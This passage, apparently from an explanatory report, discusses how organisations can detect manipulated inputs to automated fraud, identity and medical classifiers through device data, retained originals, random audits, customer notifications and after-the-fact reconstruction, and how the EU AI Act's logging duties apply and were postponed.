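Device and session data can supply such outside information. In an identity check, they may show which software supplied the video, whether the phone was simulated, and where the connection came from. FinCEN's warning signs are largely based on this kind of data. Haider adds that a phone app can usually check more about the device than a web page can, and advises organisations to ask their supplier how long it keeps session evidence. He also suggests writing down why staff approved, declined or escalated each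 application, because an outcome field does not record the reasons.

In the Shanghai case, a record of whether the camera had started would have contradicted the liveness check. But the group used a special phone, and someone who controls a phone may be able to falsify the device data it sends, so these data work best against fraudsters who don't expect them to be checked.

Keeping the original files lets investigators check details that nobody thought to record at the time. Because ABN AMRO had kept the selfies from when the accounts were opened, investigators could recognise places in the background. An employer that keeps the PDF can look for hidden text years later, even though the extraction software discarded the layout. For scans, the most useful file to keep is the original from the scanner, with a hash that shows whether anything changed afterwards.

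A hash takes little storage and reveals almost nothing about the patient, but it can prove only that two files differ, not that they are similar. To find the same damaged bumper in ten insurance claims, an insurer needs fingerprints that are similar for similar pictures, such as the short lists of numbers that Chen and colleagues use, which take far less space than the pictures.

Comparing cases can reveal a fraud when each case is plausible by itself. Identical bumpers, bank accounts or phone numbers in claims from strangers are hard to explain innocently. TechRadar's *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud* reports that the insurer Zurich UK found £109.3 million of fraudulent claims in a year, of which advanced analytics and AI identified £17.9 million, or about 16%. Zurich combines its claims with the UK company register, data from the credit-reference agency Equifax and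 the industry's register of known fraudsters. The figures are Zurich's own, published with the firm that supplies the analytics, and don't include how many honest customers the system flagged. The article does not say that any of these claims had fooled a classifier.

Keeping any of these records reduces people's privacy. Chen and colleagues warn that storing queries for longer than necessary creates a risk for users, and selfies, passports and scans are much more sensitive than the pictures submitted for classification in their work. A leak would also help other fraudsters; some of the face photos in the Amsterdam case may have come from an earlier data leak. Linking records between companies means sharing data about many honest people to find a few dishonest ones. A sensible compromise is to keep fingerprints and device data for everyone, and originals for a limited time or for riskier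 cases, though an organisation will sometimes need an original it has deleted.

### Random audits of accepted cases

None of the records described so far shows how many manipulated cases went unnoticed. To estimate that number, someone has to pick accepted cases at random and find out the truth about each one.

Even audits cannot show the current error rate by themselves, as Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves. Take the payments that a bank approved today and whose outcomes have not yet arrived. If every one of them were fraudulent, the bank would have exactly the same records today as if every one were genuine. Its records, including the results of earlier audits, therefore put no limit on the current error rate unless the bank assumes something about how quickly fraud can change. Deng's method estimates the error rate from earlier audits and adds an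 allowance for change since then. The software may approve a group of cases on its own only if

*U* + *L* × *A* ≤ the limit the company has set,

where *U* is the highest error rate compatible with the audits, *L* the fastest rise in errors the company considers possible, and *A* the average age of the audits. If 10,000 random audits find no fraud, *U* is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%, at 95% confidence for a single test. If fraud could rise by 0.01 percentage points a month and the audits are two months old on average, the total is 0.05%. A company with a limit of 0.1% could go on automating. The weak point is *L*, which nobody can read off the data, and Deng leaves the company to choose it in advance.

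Deng simulated such audits on data about online payments, European card payments and blockchain transactions. With no allowance for change, the software could handle 84%, 67% and 81% of cases alone, while people had to review 24%, 46% and 43%. Each pair adds up to more than 100% because staff also audit some of the cases the software handles. With few audits, automation could not start for a long time, but many audits used up the time it was supposed to save.

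Random audits are good at measuring common problems and poor at finding rare ones. In the example with 20 manipulated cases in a million, auditing 1% of decisions means 10,000 checks, and the chance that these include at least one manipulated case is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

For a 95% chance, the company would have to audit about 14% of all decisions, or 139,000 cases, which would take some 23,000 hours at ten minutes each. If 10,000 audits find nothing, as many as 300 manipulated cases in a million could remain. A bank may accept that limit if each case is a €240 fraud, but a hospital would not accept 300 missed cancers.

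The auditor also needs evidence from outside the log, because someone who rereads the entry for the headphones will approve the payment again. The Blue Cross audit of anaemia codes worked because the reviewers had the patients' charts, which the claims software never received. An auditor can likewise check a payment by calling the cardholder, and a CV by looking at the page itself or talking to a former employer.

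### Asking someone who knows

The cardholder knows at once whether a payment is genuine, so a company can often find out by asking. In the survey of victims in *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024), 75 people had discovered the fraud through a statement and 53 through a notification, but notifications were linked to significantly faster discovery. Some participants probably misread the timing question and counted from when they opened the statement, which would make the true advantage of notifications larger. When asked how banks could do better, participants most often suggested text messages.

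A notification costs almost nothing to send, and a thief who has only the card number can't block it. It works less well if the fraudster has taken over the victim's phone, as the gang in Changsha did, and not at all if the fraudster opened the account in a stolen name and supplied the phone number. The bank could take contact details from a public register instead, but many honest people who have recently moved would fail the check.

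In medicine, the other channel is a repeat scan, a biopsy or a blood test. These provide new evidence but cost money and take time, and some carry a risk for the patient. A doctor's approval of the software's answer is a much weaker check, as the experiment with the misleading assistant showed.

### Reconstruction after the fact

The ordinary log becomes useful once one manipulated case is discovered, because investigators then know what to search for. If a customer reports the headphones payment, the bank can list every payment from the same device, every other card used at the same shop that week and every accepted payment with a similar combination of fields. In the Amsterdam case, email addresses from the account applications matched addresses on the suspect's phone.

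A record of the model version also helps. If a trick worked against version 4.2 and the bank replaced that version in April, it can limit its search to earlier decisions. If it stored the inputs, it can run old cases through a corrected model, look at those whose outcome changes, and compensate anyone found to have been harmed. A hospital that discovered a doctored image pattern could find the patients whose scans contained it, if it had kept the scans as well as the diagnoses.

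A log can reveal a manipulated decision only if it is complete and nobody has altered it. An insider with access to the system might delete entries, so logs need protection from the people who run the classifier as well as from those who submit inputs to it.

### The EU's logging rules

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must make it possible to identify situations in which the system poses a risk, and to monitor how it performs in use. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users of these systems to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, such as face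 recognition in public places. Their logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include the logging articles. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for listed uses including recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date falls under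 the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some employers and hospitals could use older software for years without these duties.

Several of the systems in the table fall outside the rules. The list of high-risk uses excludes software for detecting financial fraud and face checks that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, and phishing filters are not on it. The EU's logging duties therefore don't apply to the cases in which criminals have made the most money, although other laws require banks to keep records.

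Where the rules do apply, an entry like the one for the headphones might well satisfy them, because Article 12 does not expressly require most systems to keep the video, page or scan, or to record where it came from. Logs must be kept for at least six months, but an error can take longer to discover. If a doctor finds out a year later that a scan had hidden a patient's cancer, a hospital that kept its logs for only the minimum period would already have deleted the entry.
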